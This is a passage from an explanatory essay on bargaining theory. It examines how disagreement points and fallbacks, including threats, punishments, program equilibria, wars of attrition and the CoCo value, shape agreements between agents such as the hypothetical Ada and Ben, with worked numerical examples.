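| Cost of the firm deciding whether to veto | Cartel | Competition if the veto reveals nothing | Competition if the veto reveals a cost below 0.444 |
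|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.188 | 0.172 | 0.198 |
| 0.22 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.112 |
| 0.7 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

The first two firms would veto the cartel and the third would not. After a veto, the other firm's average output falls from 0.172 to 0.111, while the vetoing firm produces more than before. The firms compete under the same rules again, but they do not return to the outputs they would have chosen if nobody had proposed a cartel.

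Lawsuits can work in the same way. A defendant who rejects a settlement may convince the plaintiff that the case is weak, which makes the plaintiff less likely to go to court. But a veto can also hurt the party that casts it. Suppose a buyer and a seller who fail to agree can go to a costly arbitrator, who splits any gains from trade equally. A seller who refuses a proposed trading scheme may seem to value the object highly. The buyer then expects to gain less from arbitration and is less willing to pay for it.

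These effects arise only if the fallback depends on what the parties believe. If the seller just keeps the object when a sale fails, a refusal doesn't change the fallback. The result also depends on which inferences are reasonable. Under the intuitive criterion, a looser standard, the other firm could assume that a vetoing firm has a cost of 0.562, the highest cost at which a veto could be worthwhile under any belief. No firm would then gain from a veto, and the cartel would survive. Cramton and Palfrey reject such beliefs because the firms that would gain from a veto are not the firms that the other side believes cast it. Their argument is good if firms think carefully about each other, but real negotiators may infer less from a refusal, or infer the wrong thing.

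DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining assumes that neither agent has private information, so it leaves out this effect. Without that assumption, an agent that reports in advance what it will do if bargaining fails may want to make its policy depend on how it failed.

A fallback can also be unstable because the agents would all rather replace it. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, studied rules that turn people's private information into a joint decision. They compared six definitions of efficiency, which differ in when they measure welfare and whether they account for incentives to misreport private information. People may unanimously reject a rule even if it is efficient under a definition that accounts for those incentives. An outsider who doesn't know their private information can't find a rule that would be better for all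 of them whatever that information is, but each person knows more about their own position than the outsider does.

Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if it can withstand such a unanimous rejection, and they prove that efficient durable rules exist. If Ada and Ben's old arrangement is not durable, they may return to it and soon replace it, so (4, 2) would be a poor guide to what each gets if they fail to agree.

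Cramton and Palfrey avoid this difficulty by assuming that the players can commit not to renegotiate. They suggest that a contract could require each party to pay a large sum to a third party if they ever renegotiated. But they point out that the third party has reason to waive the penalty for a small fee, since it gets nothing unless the parties renegotiate. The timing of commitment also matters, because agents who commit before learning their private information cannot reveal it by accepting or refusing. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) examines how this timing interacts with private information.

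### Which baseline a fair bargain may assume

Even if Ada and Ben know what will happen if they fail to agree, they may disagree about whether that outcome is a fair starting point. The Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite raised this issue in a 1954 lecture about two musicians in adjoining flats. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet, and each disturbs the other if they play at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1.

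| What happens in an evening | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Braithwaite supposed that if the two men failed to agree, both would play. This is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew prefers it to silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear from failure and can hold out for more. Braithwaite proposed that Matthew should play on 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

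With the same fallback and payoffs, the Nash solution gives Luke much less, only one evening in 14. If the fallback were silence instead, he would get 13 evenings in 42, or nearly a third. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about what the two men do when they disagree, since their tastes in music are the same in both cases.

Unlike the Nash solution, Braithwaite's method also requires a common unit for the two bachelors' satisfaction, which he derived from the geometry of their payoffs. The philosopher Patrick Suppes welcomed the use of mathematics in ethics, but in his 1958 review of Braithwaite's lecture he doubted that the bachelors would accept an arbitrator's advice on geometrical grounds.

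The political philosopher John Rawls had a more basic objection. He imagined Matthew as a jazz drummer who did not care whether Luke played, and Luke as a violinist. Under Braithwaite's analysis, Matthew could then play whenever he liked, and this would count as fair. Rawls accepted that game theory might describe how self-interested people behave, but denied that people's power to hold out determines what they are owed. Decades later, in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he wrote that distribution by "threat advantage" was "not the basis of political justice". He held that historical accidents and bargaining advantages should not affect an agreement on the basic rules of a society, and he used an equal division as the baseline for measuring the gains from cooperation.

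Any baseline that gives Ada and Ben equal payoffs leads to (6, 6) under the Nash solution. But Rawls's argument was about principles for a whole society, and it does not automatically extend to every private deal. An equal baseline also does not change what would happen if Ada and Ben failed to agree. If Ada could get 7 by refusing, she would have no self-interested reason to accept a fair offer of 6.

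The economist James Buchanan tried to avoid assuming equality. In *Constitutional Contract* (1975), he asked how property rights could emerge among self-interested people with different abilities, tastes and surroundings. He began with two people on separate islands, then put them on the same one. If each left the other's goods alone, one might get ten bananas for six units of effort and the other twelve for five. But each would gain by raiding the other's store, so both would spend effort on raiding and on guarding what they had. Eventually, neither could gain by changing how they divided their effort between raiding, guarding and producing. Buchanan called this the "natural distribution", a term he took from Winston Bush.

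For Buchanan, the natural distribution is the only position that stands out before people make any contracts. Peaceful production has no special status, because nothing yet makes anyone respect it. From the natural distribution, both people can gain by agreeing to disarm, so that they spend less on raiding and guarding and more on producing. Ada and Ben would reach (6, 6) through such an agreement if mutual defection were their natural distribution.

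A promise to respect each other's property may not be enough to secure an agreement. Someone who gets more by stealing than by working would lose from such a promise and accept it only if the other person first handed over some goods. Buchanan also allowed that a much stronger party might offer a contract of slavery, and that a weaker one might accept it because anarchy would be even worse. An agreement that starts from the natural distribution therefore carries over whatever advantage each side had in the use of force, which is a serious problem if that distribution is supposed to make the agreement fair, but less of a problem if the aim is to explain which agreements people would accept.

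In *The Limits of Liberty*, the book that contains this chapter, Buchanan proposed to work from existing institutions, not to undo them and start again from anarchy. He wrote, "We start from here, from where we are". A later chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, connects existing rights to the natural distribution through "renegotiation expectations". People are more likely to accept their present rights if those rights are close to what they could expect from negotiating again. On this view, Ben has reason to challenge an arrangement that gives him much less than the 6 he could expect from a fresh start at (1, 1).

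In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) argued that a bargain should start from what people would have if nobody had improved their own position by making someone else's worse. He called this condition "the proviso", adapting it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who had required those who take unowned resources to leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier rejected both Buchanan's baseline and John Harsanyi's, which was the outcome that the parties' threats would produce.

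Gauthier's case for the proviso is about whether people keep the bargain afterwards. In a passage quoted in the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), he imagined someone who seizes the products of his labour and then proposes a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." Gauthier argued that cooperation on such terms tends to be unstable because it depends on ideology, historical accident or unequal technology. If Ada had to measure her gains from (3, 4), where Ben still has his boat, she would get 5.5 instead of 7, but Ben would have no grievance to make him break the agreement.

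That trade is worthwhile for Ada only if Ben's resentment would otherwise reduce her payoff by more than 1.5. It might, if she had to watch him constantly or if he could walk away at any time. But if both have submitted programs they cannot change, Ben's program will carry out the agreement however he feels about it. Gauthier's argument from compliance is therefore much weaker for agents that can bind themselves, although Ben might refuse to bind himself to terms he considers unjust.

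Critics have also questioned whether Gauthier can justify the proviso without assuming some morality from the start. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, agrees that bargaining from an unfair initial position will lead to an unfair outcome. But he observes that the agreement in Gauthier's theory presupposes rights, so the theory does not ground rights in a contract. Gauthier answers that rational people would accept the proviso because they want cooperation that others will willingly support. This appeal to self-interest is not fully convincing, because someone who profits from raiding may still prefer a larger share of a less secure agreement.

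The proviso can also be hard to apply when people get in each other's way without taking anything. Under Gauthier's test, one person worsens another's situation if the other would have fared better in that person's absence. Without a neighbour, Luke and Matthew could each play every evening and get 1, but no schedule gives them both that much when they live side by side. If one of them plays, he worsens the other's situation, but if he keeps quiet to avoid this, he is worse off than he would be without a neighbour, so a further rule has to settle which of them may play.

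### Bargaining between moral theories

In all these cases, something would actually happen if the parties failed to agree, but this isn't true when the "parties" are moral theories and one person has to choose between them. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) explored using bargaining between moral theories to make decisions when a person is unsure which theory is true. They multiplied the theories' gains over a disagreement point, as Nash did, but gave more weight to theories the person finds more probable.

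The disagreement point can be defined in several ways. The "anti-utopia point" gives each theory its worst possible payoff, either among all available options or only among those on the Pareto frontier. The "random dictator point" is the average result of letting one theory, drawn at random according to its probability, make the decision. The disagreement point could also be set by something outside the comparison, such as the outcome of doing nothing.

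The choice of fallback can change the recommendation. In one example, a grant-maker comparing four applications is undecided between a theory on which all sentient animals matter and one on which only humans do.

| Application | All animals matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
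| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are worse than cash transfers on both theories, so they are not a serious option. Suppose the grant-maker finds the two theories equally probable. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst payoff on the Pareto frontier, (10, 0), the Nash solution is the disease programme. If it is each theory's worst payoff across all four applications, (−50, 0), the solution is cash transfers. If it is the random dictator point, (15, 5), the solution is a lottery that picks the disease programme with probability 7/9 and the leaflets with probability 2/9.

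Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a hopeless application should not affect the choice among the others, and take this as a reason to prefer a disagreement point that ignores such options. This rules out using the worst payoff from all four applications as that point, but it does not settle which of the other possible points to use. Because there is no fact about what would happen after a disagreement, they can judge a disagreement point only by whether it leads to sensible recommendations. Choosing the point therefore requires some of the moral judgement that the bargaining was meant to replace.

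In 2019 they tentatively concluded that their approach was worse than at least one version of the main alternative, choosing the option with the highest expected moral value. The version they published in 2024 leaves open which of the two is better.

If the fallback is meant to give Ada and Ben something to bargain over, a random dictator would be a poor choice. A coin toss between their favourite protocols is already on the Pareto frontier, so bargaining would produce no surplus.

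## Unconditional defection, and whether agents would carry it out

If talks fail, both agents may defect, which gives Ada and Ben 1 each. In a program game, the programs defect automatically once the talks have failed. Agents that cannot bind themselves must decide at that point whether to defect, and they may no longer want to.

### Copy-matching programs

The simplest program with this fallback is the copy-matching program, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper; DiGiovanni and colleagues quote a version that McAfee published in 1984. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) calls such programs "CliqueBots".

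Tennenholtz built on John von Neumann's principle, set out in the 1940s, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A copy-matching program uses the other program only as a file. It compares the other program's text with its own and does not work out what the other program would do.

Once the program finds a difference, it defects whatever the other program does. It therefore treats a program that would cooperate on other terms the same as one that would exploit it. This is why Ada's program for X and Ben's program for Y defect against each other. Two programs for X would also defect against each other if one contained an extra space.

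Programs that simulate each other, instead of comparing texts, can ignore an extra space. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that they cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers. Simulation also doesn't settle the choice between X and Y. Even if Ada's program correctly predicted that Ben's would hold out for Y, it would still have to give way or clash.

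In some games, the outcome is worse when two programs punish each other than when only one does. Tennenholtz's general program responds to a mismatch by holding the other player to its minmax payoff, which is what that player gets if it responds as well as it can. When both programs punish at once, neither responds that well. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each hopes that the other will swerve. The harshest thing a driver can do is keep going straight. The other driver can survive this by swerving, but if both programs punish, neither driver swerves and the cars crash.

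### One punishment, many agreements

In the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, each player's commitment includes an explicit fallback. Each player submits a deal, a number between 0 and 1, and an action to play if there is no deal, which Kalai and colleagues call a "fall-back strategy". If both players name the same deal, their numbers settle any lottery in it. The players add the numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. In an even lottery between X and Y, a result below 0.5 could mean X and a higher one Y. If one player picks a number at random, every result is equally likely whatever number the other submits, so the other cannot bias the draw. If the players name different deals, each plays its own fallback action.

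Suppose Ada and Ben both choose defection as their fallback, and that neither can get more than 1 against a defector. If Ben names X, Ada can't do better than naming X too, because naming any other deal leaves her with 1. Agreeing on any other feasible deal that gives each agent at least 1 is also an equilibrium, including Y, every lottery between X and Y, and even a deal to keep the status quo. All these equilibria have the same fallback, so Ada can't work out which deal to name from the fallback alone.

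Ada and Ben may not need such a harsh fallback. A fallback supports a deal as long as neither agent can gain by triggering it. If each agent's old behaviour was already its best reply to the other's, returning to it would give Ada 4 and Ben 2, while every lottery between X and Y gives each of them at least 4. The additional deals that defection would support all leave somebody worse off than the status quo. A harsher fallback would be useful if one agent could trigger a return to the status quo and then exploit the other's old behaviour.

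Some punishments work only if they are unpredictable. Kalai and colleagues describe a game between a trend setter, who wants to wear a different style from the other player, and a copier, who wants to wear the same one. To keep the other's payoff as low as possible, each has to choose between two styles at random. But if the chosen style is part of a commitment that the other player's device can read, that device can respond to it. Their proof therefore excludes devices that react to the other player's choice of fallback. Programs with fully readable code would need another way to hide the choice, such as picking the style after both programs are final.

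In another of their examples, divorcing spouses each hire either a flexible or a tough lawyer. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. Whatever one spouse does, the other never does worse by hiring a flexible lawyer than a tough one. But this example has only one cooperative outcome. If flexible lawyers came in two types, one for X and one for Y, neither type would always be the best choice.

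Kalai and colleagues recognise that players still have to coordinate on one of the many equilibria. They give the example of a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office who can each sign any of many contracts, but the sale goes ahead only if both sign the same one. Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine the two choosing the same contract without communication, but think it fairly likely if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. Talking certainly helps if the two don't mind which contract they sign, but it helps less if each prefers a different one, because each then has a reason to say that it will sign no other.

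A contract can also include a compromise. For a custody dispute, Kalai and colleagues suggest a contract that awards custody by a jointly controlled lottery, which gives each parent an equal chance. The parents still have to choose this contract over the ones that award custody to a particular parent.

### Insisting or giving way

If Ada and Ben cannot coordinate in advance, their choice between X and Y is itself a game. Each names one protocol without knowing the other's choice. They adopt a protocol only if both name it, and otherwise both defect. Ada's payoff comes first.

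| | Ben insists on Y | Ben gives way and names X |
|---|---|---|
| Ada insists on X | (1, 1) | (8, 4) |
| Ada gives way and names Y | (4, 8) | (1, 1) |

The game has two equilibria in which one agent insists and the other gives way. Neither agent has reason to expect one of these over the other, because their positions are identical. In a third, mixed equilibrium, both agents choose at random.

Let q be the probability that Ben insists. If Ada insists, she gets 8 when he gives way and 1 when he insists, for an average of 8 − 7q. If she gives way, she gets 4 when he insists and 1 when he also gives way, for an average of 1 + 3q. She is willing to choose at random only if these averages are equal, so q must be 0.7. By the same reasoning, Ada also insists with probability 0.7.

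They fail to agree if both insist (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) or if both give way (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%), so they fail 58% of the time. Each expects a payoff of 3.1, which is less than the 4 that either would get under the other's favourite protocol.

A milder fallback of (3, 3) makes failure less damaging. Each agent then insists with probability 5/6, and they fail to agree 72% of the time, but the expected payoff rises to 3.83.

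This last result depends on what happens when both give way. Suppose they then hold an even lottery between X and Y, which gives each an average of 6.

| Fallback | If both give way | Chance that each insists | Chance of failure | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Fallback | 70% | 58% | 3.1 |
| (3, 3) | Fallback | 83% | 72% | 3.83 |
| (1, 1) | Even lottery | 40% | 16% | 5.2 |
| (3, 3) | Even lottery | 67% | 44% | 4.67 |

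Under either rule, the agents insist more often when the fallback is milder. But under the lottery rule, a milder fallback lowers the expected payoff, because the agents clash in cases where at least one would otherwise have given way. A harsh fallback can therefore benefit both agents if it makes them more willing to compromise and the rules turn that willingness into an agreement.

If the fallback is the status quo, the two agents are no longer in the same position, because only Ben risks anything by insisting. If the fallback were (4, 4), neither agent would risk anything.

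The 58% is a benchmark rather than a forecast, because the mixed equilibrium requires each agent to know exactly how likely the other is to insist. Without that knowledge, Ada should insist whenever she thinks Ben is less than 70% likely to insist. If she and Ben each think the other is 50% likely to insist, both insist and they are certain to fail. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this kind of outcome a "subjective equilibrium", and it also occurred in their scheduling example.

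### Learning agents with different norms

Learning agents can run into the same problem. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) studies it in several simulated environments where agents could cooperate in more than one way. The agents that followed a fixed norm about what counts as cooperation had difficulty bargaining with each other. An agent that regards only X as cooperation will mistake an honest attempt at Y for defection.

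The researchers also tested agents that could adapt their norms. They based these on approximate Markov tit-for-tat, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich's 2017 method for building agents that cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors. The adaptive agents did better in bargaining problems, but the more robustly they cooperated, the easier they were to exploit. If Ada will accept either X or Y, she will clash with fewer agents, but Ben then has a reason to hold out for Y.

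In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, language models successfully wrote programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation is an obvious shared aim. These results do not show how often models that favour rival protocols would fail to agree on one.

### Defection without binding commitments

Now suppose Ada and Ben cannot bind themselves. If the base game is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, they will still defect when the talks fail, because each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In Chicken, a driver who has promised to go straight will want to swerve after seeing that the other driver won't.

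Agents that meet repeatedly may carry out even a costly fallback if doing so affects what happens later. *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model* (Houba and Wen, 2007) analyses two players who take turns making offers. After each refusal, they play a "disagreement game" once before the other player makes an offer. In earlier models of this type, for example, a union decides after each failed offer whether to strike until the next one.

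The players' actions in the disagreement game must be part of an equilibrium. Suppose Ben could get 2 more this round by not defecting, and values a payoff next round at 0.9 times the same payoff now. He will still defect if doing so makes his average payoff in later rounds at least 2 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.22, higher than it would be in the worst equilibrium he could face. A small but lasting reward can thus make a large immediate sacrifice worthwhile. This is also how an agent might credibly use defection to extract concessions.

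This condition rules out some fallbacks but allows many others. If mutual defection is an equilibrium of the disagreement game, playing it after every refusal qualifies, and other behaviour may qualify too. The negotiation therefore usually has many equilibria, including some in which the players agree late or never, even though they know each other's payoffs. Delay can even be efficient if the players differ in patience, because the impatient player can take more of the early payoffs and the patient player more of the later ones.

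### Miller and Watson's theory of disagreement

*A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013) narrows down the possibilities by requiring that what agents do after failed talks not depend on how the talks broke down. In the paper's model, two players interact over many rounds. At the start of each round, they negotiate over how to play from then on, and they can pay each other money. Then they act. If they fail to agree, they make no payments, play some fallback for that round, and negotiate again in the next.

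Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, call the new condition "No-Fault Disagreement". Under it, the fallback may depend on what the players did in earlier rounds, but not on who made the last offer, what it was, or whether anybody made a voluntary payment.

Without this condition, the players' expectations could sustain almost any division. If both expected Ben to do badly after refusing X, he would accept X, and Ada would likewise accept Y if both expected her to do badly after refusing it. The fallback would depend on which offer was refused, so there would be no single disagreement point from which to measure the gains.

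Two further conditions require the players to follow certain agreements. The first applies when they agree to continue in a way that the same equilibrium already prescribes for some other course of events. The second applies when they agree to switch to one of the best equilibria that satisfy the other conditions. Miller and Watson proved that equilibria of this kind always exist, however patient the players are, and that they all give the players the same total payoff.

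Miller and Watson's 2009 draft *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation* shows how this works in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between players with equal bargaining power. The payoffs here are those from the first section: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other. Suppose again that a payoff next round is worth 0.9 times as much as one now, and that Ben cheated in the last round.

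If the next talks fail, Ada defects for a round while Ben cooperates, so she gets 5 and he gets 0. Ben could get 1 by defecting too, so he needs a reason to cooperate. His terms improve slightly in the following round if he cooperates, but he starts again from the worst terms if he defects. An improvement of 0.11 in his average payoff is enough to persuade him to cooperate.

With these numbers, the disagreement point is (4.45, 1.45) in average payoffs per round. The total is 5.9, compared with 6 from lasting cooperation. Ada and Ben split the 0.1 gain equally and agree on (4.5, 1.5), which they reach by cooperating at once and having Ben pay Ada. If Ada had been the cheat, the agreement would have been (1.5, 4.5).

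A player who cheats therefore gains 2 in one round but averages 1.5 a round afterwards instead of 3. The later losses outweigh the gain, so Ada and Ben can sustain cooperation, as long as a payoff next round is worth at least 57% as much to them as the same payoff now.

Suppose the fallback is mutual defection, regardless of who cheated. After Ben cheats, he and Ada each get 1 a round for as long as they disagree. Their positions are equal, so they agree to go back to 3 each. Ben has kept the 5 he got by cheating and lost nothing. Ada could do the same to him, so neither can trust the other to cooperate, and both end up with 1 a round. Continued cooperation would be no better as a fallback, because a cheater would again go straight back to 3.

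Mutual defection doesn't deter cheating here because it hurts the cheat and the victim equally, and both would gladly renegotiate to escape it. To deter cheating, the fallback has to leave the cheat in a worse bargaining position than the victim. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means a round in which one player defects and the other cooperates, which gives a total payoff of 5 instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation. Sustaining a good agreement can therefore require poor play when the players disagree. In a program game, mutual defection does deter cheating because the programs cannot renegotiate.

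In many other games, the fallback can follow a simpler plan, which Miller and Watson (2013) describe in *Supplement to "A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Bargaining"*. The fallback has two versions, one bad for Ada and one bad for Ben. If only one player cheats, the next round uses the version that is bad for that player. If both cheat or neither does, they choose the version at random. The player disadvantaged by the current version is already playing a best reply, so it needs no further incentive. The other player may be making a sacrifice, but if it refused, the next round would use the version that is bad for it.

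This plan does not work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best reply is always to defect, so a player at a disadvantage has to get some reward for cooperating. It does work for two competing firms. The favoured firm produces slightly more than usual under competition, and the other's best reply is to produce slightly less. This small difference is enough for patient firms to sustain a cartel, so the favoured firm does not have to flood the market, which would hold its rival's profit to zero but also eliminate its own.

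The fallback also affects how much people produce when one side works for the other. In Miller and Watson's 2023 article, a worker's effort benefits the employer more than it burdens the worker. If the worker has earned a reward and the two fail to agree, they don't work together for a round, then continue on terms that favour the worker. The employer pays a bonus to avoid this. If the worker has shirked and they fail to agree, the worker puts in full effort anyway, so an agreement would gain them nothing and there is no bonus to negotiate. An employer with more bargaining power keeps more of the gain from agreement and pays smaller bonuses, so the worker makes less effort and the total payoff falls.

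No-Fault Disagreement is the assumption that people blame no one for a breakdown, though they often do blame the side that walked out. The assumption is easier to defend when nobody has private information, since a refusal then reveals nothing new. In Cramton and Palfrey's cartel, a veto revealed something about a firm's costs, so the other firms had good reason to respond to it. Programs could also violate the assumption, because a programmer can make the fallback depend on the offer the program refused.

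The theory also doesn't predict how often agents will fail to agree. In the 2009 draft, Miller and Watson point to strikes and lockouts as evidence that negotiating parties destroy value while they disagree. But the players in their model always reach an agreement, and the fallback affects them only because they know what it would be. Miller and Watson expected that explaining actual failures would require adding something to the model, such as excessive optimism or private information.

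The theory also leaves a gap in Ada and Ben's case, because its players fall back on whatever they arranged in their most recent agreement. If players have never agreed on anything, their fallback has to come from something outside the relationship, such as a social norm.

### Holding out while cooperation is suspended

Agents that can resume talks may also refuse an agreement for now, in the hope that the other side will give way later. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models two states that must settle on one of two deals before they can cooperate, where each state prefers a different deal. While they hold out, both are harmed by the lack of cooperation, and the first to give up accepts the other's preferred deal. If they give up at the same moment, a fair lottery picks the deal. Economists call such a contest a war of attrition. Once the states have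 chosen a deal, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each may be tempted to cheat.

Fearon showed that if there is any chance of delay in equilibrium, each state concedes at a constant rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. The same reasoning applies to Ada and Ben. Suppose their payoffs are yearly, they each get 1 while they hold out, and they discount the future at 10% a year.

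Ben gives up 3 a year by waiting instead of accepting X. If Ada gives way first, he will get 8 a year instead of 4, and an extra 4 a year for ever is worth 40 today. He is therefore indifferent between waiting and accepting X if Ada gives way at a rate of 3/40, or 7.5% a year. Ben gives way at the same rate, so the combined rate is 15% a year and the average delay is 6.7 years.

| Payoffs while holding out | Discount rate | Average delay | Average payoff, counting the delay |
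|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 10% | 6.7 years | 4 |
| (3, 3) | 10% | 20 years | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 5% | 13.3 years | 4 |
| (3, 3) | 5% | 40 years | 4 |

The average payoff is always 4, because each agent is indifferent between holding out and immediately accepting the other's favourite protocol. With a milder fallback, the agents lose less in each year of disagreement, but they hold out so much longer that their average payoff doesn't improve.

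Fearon's main result is that states hold out longer for a better deal when they care a lot about the future (a low discount rate), because the better deal is worth more to them and they mind waiting less. Political scientists had argued that such states cooperate more easily, since each has more to lose by cheating. Fearon agreed that this makes a deal easier to enforce, but showed that it can also delay agreement. States have less reason to hold out if they expect to cooperate only for a limited time, as when central banks intervene together to stabilise a currency.

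A bad fallback helps cooperation in both phases of Fearon's model, because states lose more by holding out during bargaining and have less to gain from cheating once they have a deal. Lopsided deals are the hardest to enforce, because the state with the smaller share gains more by cheating until the other notices. If neither possible deal would last, the states have no reason to negotiate seriously.

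Fearon assumed that both states would punish cheating by defecting forever after the first violation. He said that none of his main results depended critically on this choice, as long as what happened in the negotiations did not affect the punishment. But Miller and Watson's argument casts doubt on the punishment itself, because two states that were both suffering from it would have a strong reason to negotiate again. To survive renegotiation, a punishment would have to treat the state that cheated worse than the victim.

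In a second version of the model, each state knows its own cost of not cooperating but not the other's. States with low costs hold out longer, which shows the other side that their costs are low. If each cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, the winner of the contest takes the whole benefit of cooperation (worth 1 a year), and the discount rate is 10%, the average delay is about 11 years.

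Only some of the equilibria produce these long delays. In others, one side is likely to concede immediately. Fearon gave an example in which each state loses five times the amount in dispute by not cooperating. At a discount rate of 10%, the states then agree within a year about 63% of the time, even in the least efficient equilibrium.

The restriction to two deals also matters, because Ada and Ben could compromise on a lottery, and fully informed bargainers typically agree at once in models that let them offer any division. Fearon acknowledged this, but cited work by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul on bargainers who are unsure of each other's strategies. Under almost any bargaining procedure, negotiations between such bargainers come to resemble a war of attrition as the time between offers shrinks. Their uncertainty is similar to the problem DiGiovanni describes, in which agents cannot be sure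 how firmly the other side has committed to its demand.

Fearon draws his evidence from case studies of negotiations over arms, trade and finance, which often stalled because neither side would back down. In their study of the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, for example, Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little sign that fear of cheating had held up the talks. But such studies probably understate the problem of cheating. If states negotiate seriously only when they expect to be able to enforce a deal, researchers who study negotiations will rarely see the cases in which states feared cheating most.

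## Fallbacks chosen as threats

Under the Nash solution, an agent gains by lowering the other's fallback payoff, so Ben has a reason to look for a fallback that hurts Ada, even if it also hurts him. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's bargaining theory to situations where players can make such threats.

### Nash's threat game

In the first stage of Nash's model, each player independently commits to a threat, which is the action it will take if the players don't agree. The two threats determine the disagreement point. In the second stage, the players receive the payoffs given by the Nash bargaining solution for that disagreement point.

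If the players can transfer payoffs to each other one for one, only the difference between their fallback payoffs affects the split. Each one-point increase in Ada's fallback payoff minus Ben's gives Ada half a point more and Ben half a point less, so Ada wants to maximize this difference and Ben wants to minimize it. Choosing threats is therefore a zero-sum game, even though both players gain from agreeing.

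Suppose Ada and Ben would both defect if they failed to agree, for payoffs of (1, 1). Ben then finds a way to sabotage Ada's work that would lower her payoff by 4 and his by 1. If he threatens to use it, the fallback becomes (−3, 0). Ada's fallback payoff minus Ben's falls from 0 to −3, and the agreement moves from (6, 6) to (4.5, 7.5), which they can reach with a lottery that picks Y seven times in eight. In general, a threat that would lower the target's payoff by h and the threatener's by c shifts (h − c)/2 from the target to the threatener, so it benefits the threatener whenever h is greater than c.

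Ada may have a threat too. Suppose she can raid Ben's stores, which lowers his payoff by 3 and hers by 1. The table lists the fallback for each pair of threats, followed by the agreement.

| | Ben would defect | Ben would sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Ada would defect | (1, 1), then (6, 6) | (−3, 0), then (4.5, 7.5) |
| Ada would raid | (0, −2), then (7, 5) | (−4, −3), then (5.5, 6.5) |

Ada gains 1 by threatening to raid, whatever Ben does, and Ben gains 1.5 by threatening sabotage, whatever Ada does. So both make their threats, and they agree on (5.5, 6.5). The threats largely cancel out, but each agent would now lose 9.5 instead of 5 if they failed to agree. The larger loss doesn't matter in Nash's model, where the players always agree, but it matters a lot for agents that sometimes commit to incompatible demands.

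The theory also covers players who can't transfer payoffs. Abreu and Pearce (2007) explain in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* that every pair of threats leads to an efficient agreement, so anything that raises one player's final payoff lowers the other's. Nash proved that the threat game always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria give the same final payoffs, unlike the equilibria of his demand game.

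The threat depends on Ben's commitment to carry it out. If the talks failed, he would rather defect than sabotage, because defecting would get him 1 and sabotage would get him 0.

### The CoCo value

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) turned Nash's idea into a formula for any two-player game with binding agreements and side payments. In its example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally.

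| | Second vendor at the airport | Second vendor at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor at the airport | (120, 40) | (240, 200) |
| First vendor at the beach | (600, 80) | (300, 100) |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement they both go there and earn $400 between them. They could earn $680 if the second vendor went to the airport.

Kalai and Kalai split the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each player gets half the total payoff, so both want the largest total, which gives each vendor 340. In the competitive part, the first player gets half the difference between their payoffs and the second player loses the same amount. Both vendors choose the beach in this part, which is worth 100 to the first vendor and −100 to the second. Adding the two parts gives the first vendor 440 and the second 240. The first vendor takes the beach,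 earns $600 and pays the second vendor $160 to stay at the airport.

This is the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. It gives the same result as Nash's threat game, because an even split of the surplus over (300, 100) is also (440, 240). *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) points out that Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten all proposed solutions that coincide for two-player games of this kind. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a formula for a related value with any number of players, and notes that economists have rarely applied it.

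Kalai and Kalai also showed that the CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies five conditions:

- The players' payoffs add up to the largest possible total.
- A player who gets more than the other in every outcome also gets more in the solution.
- Adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value.
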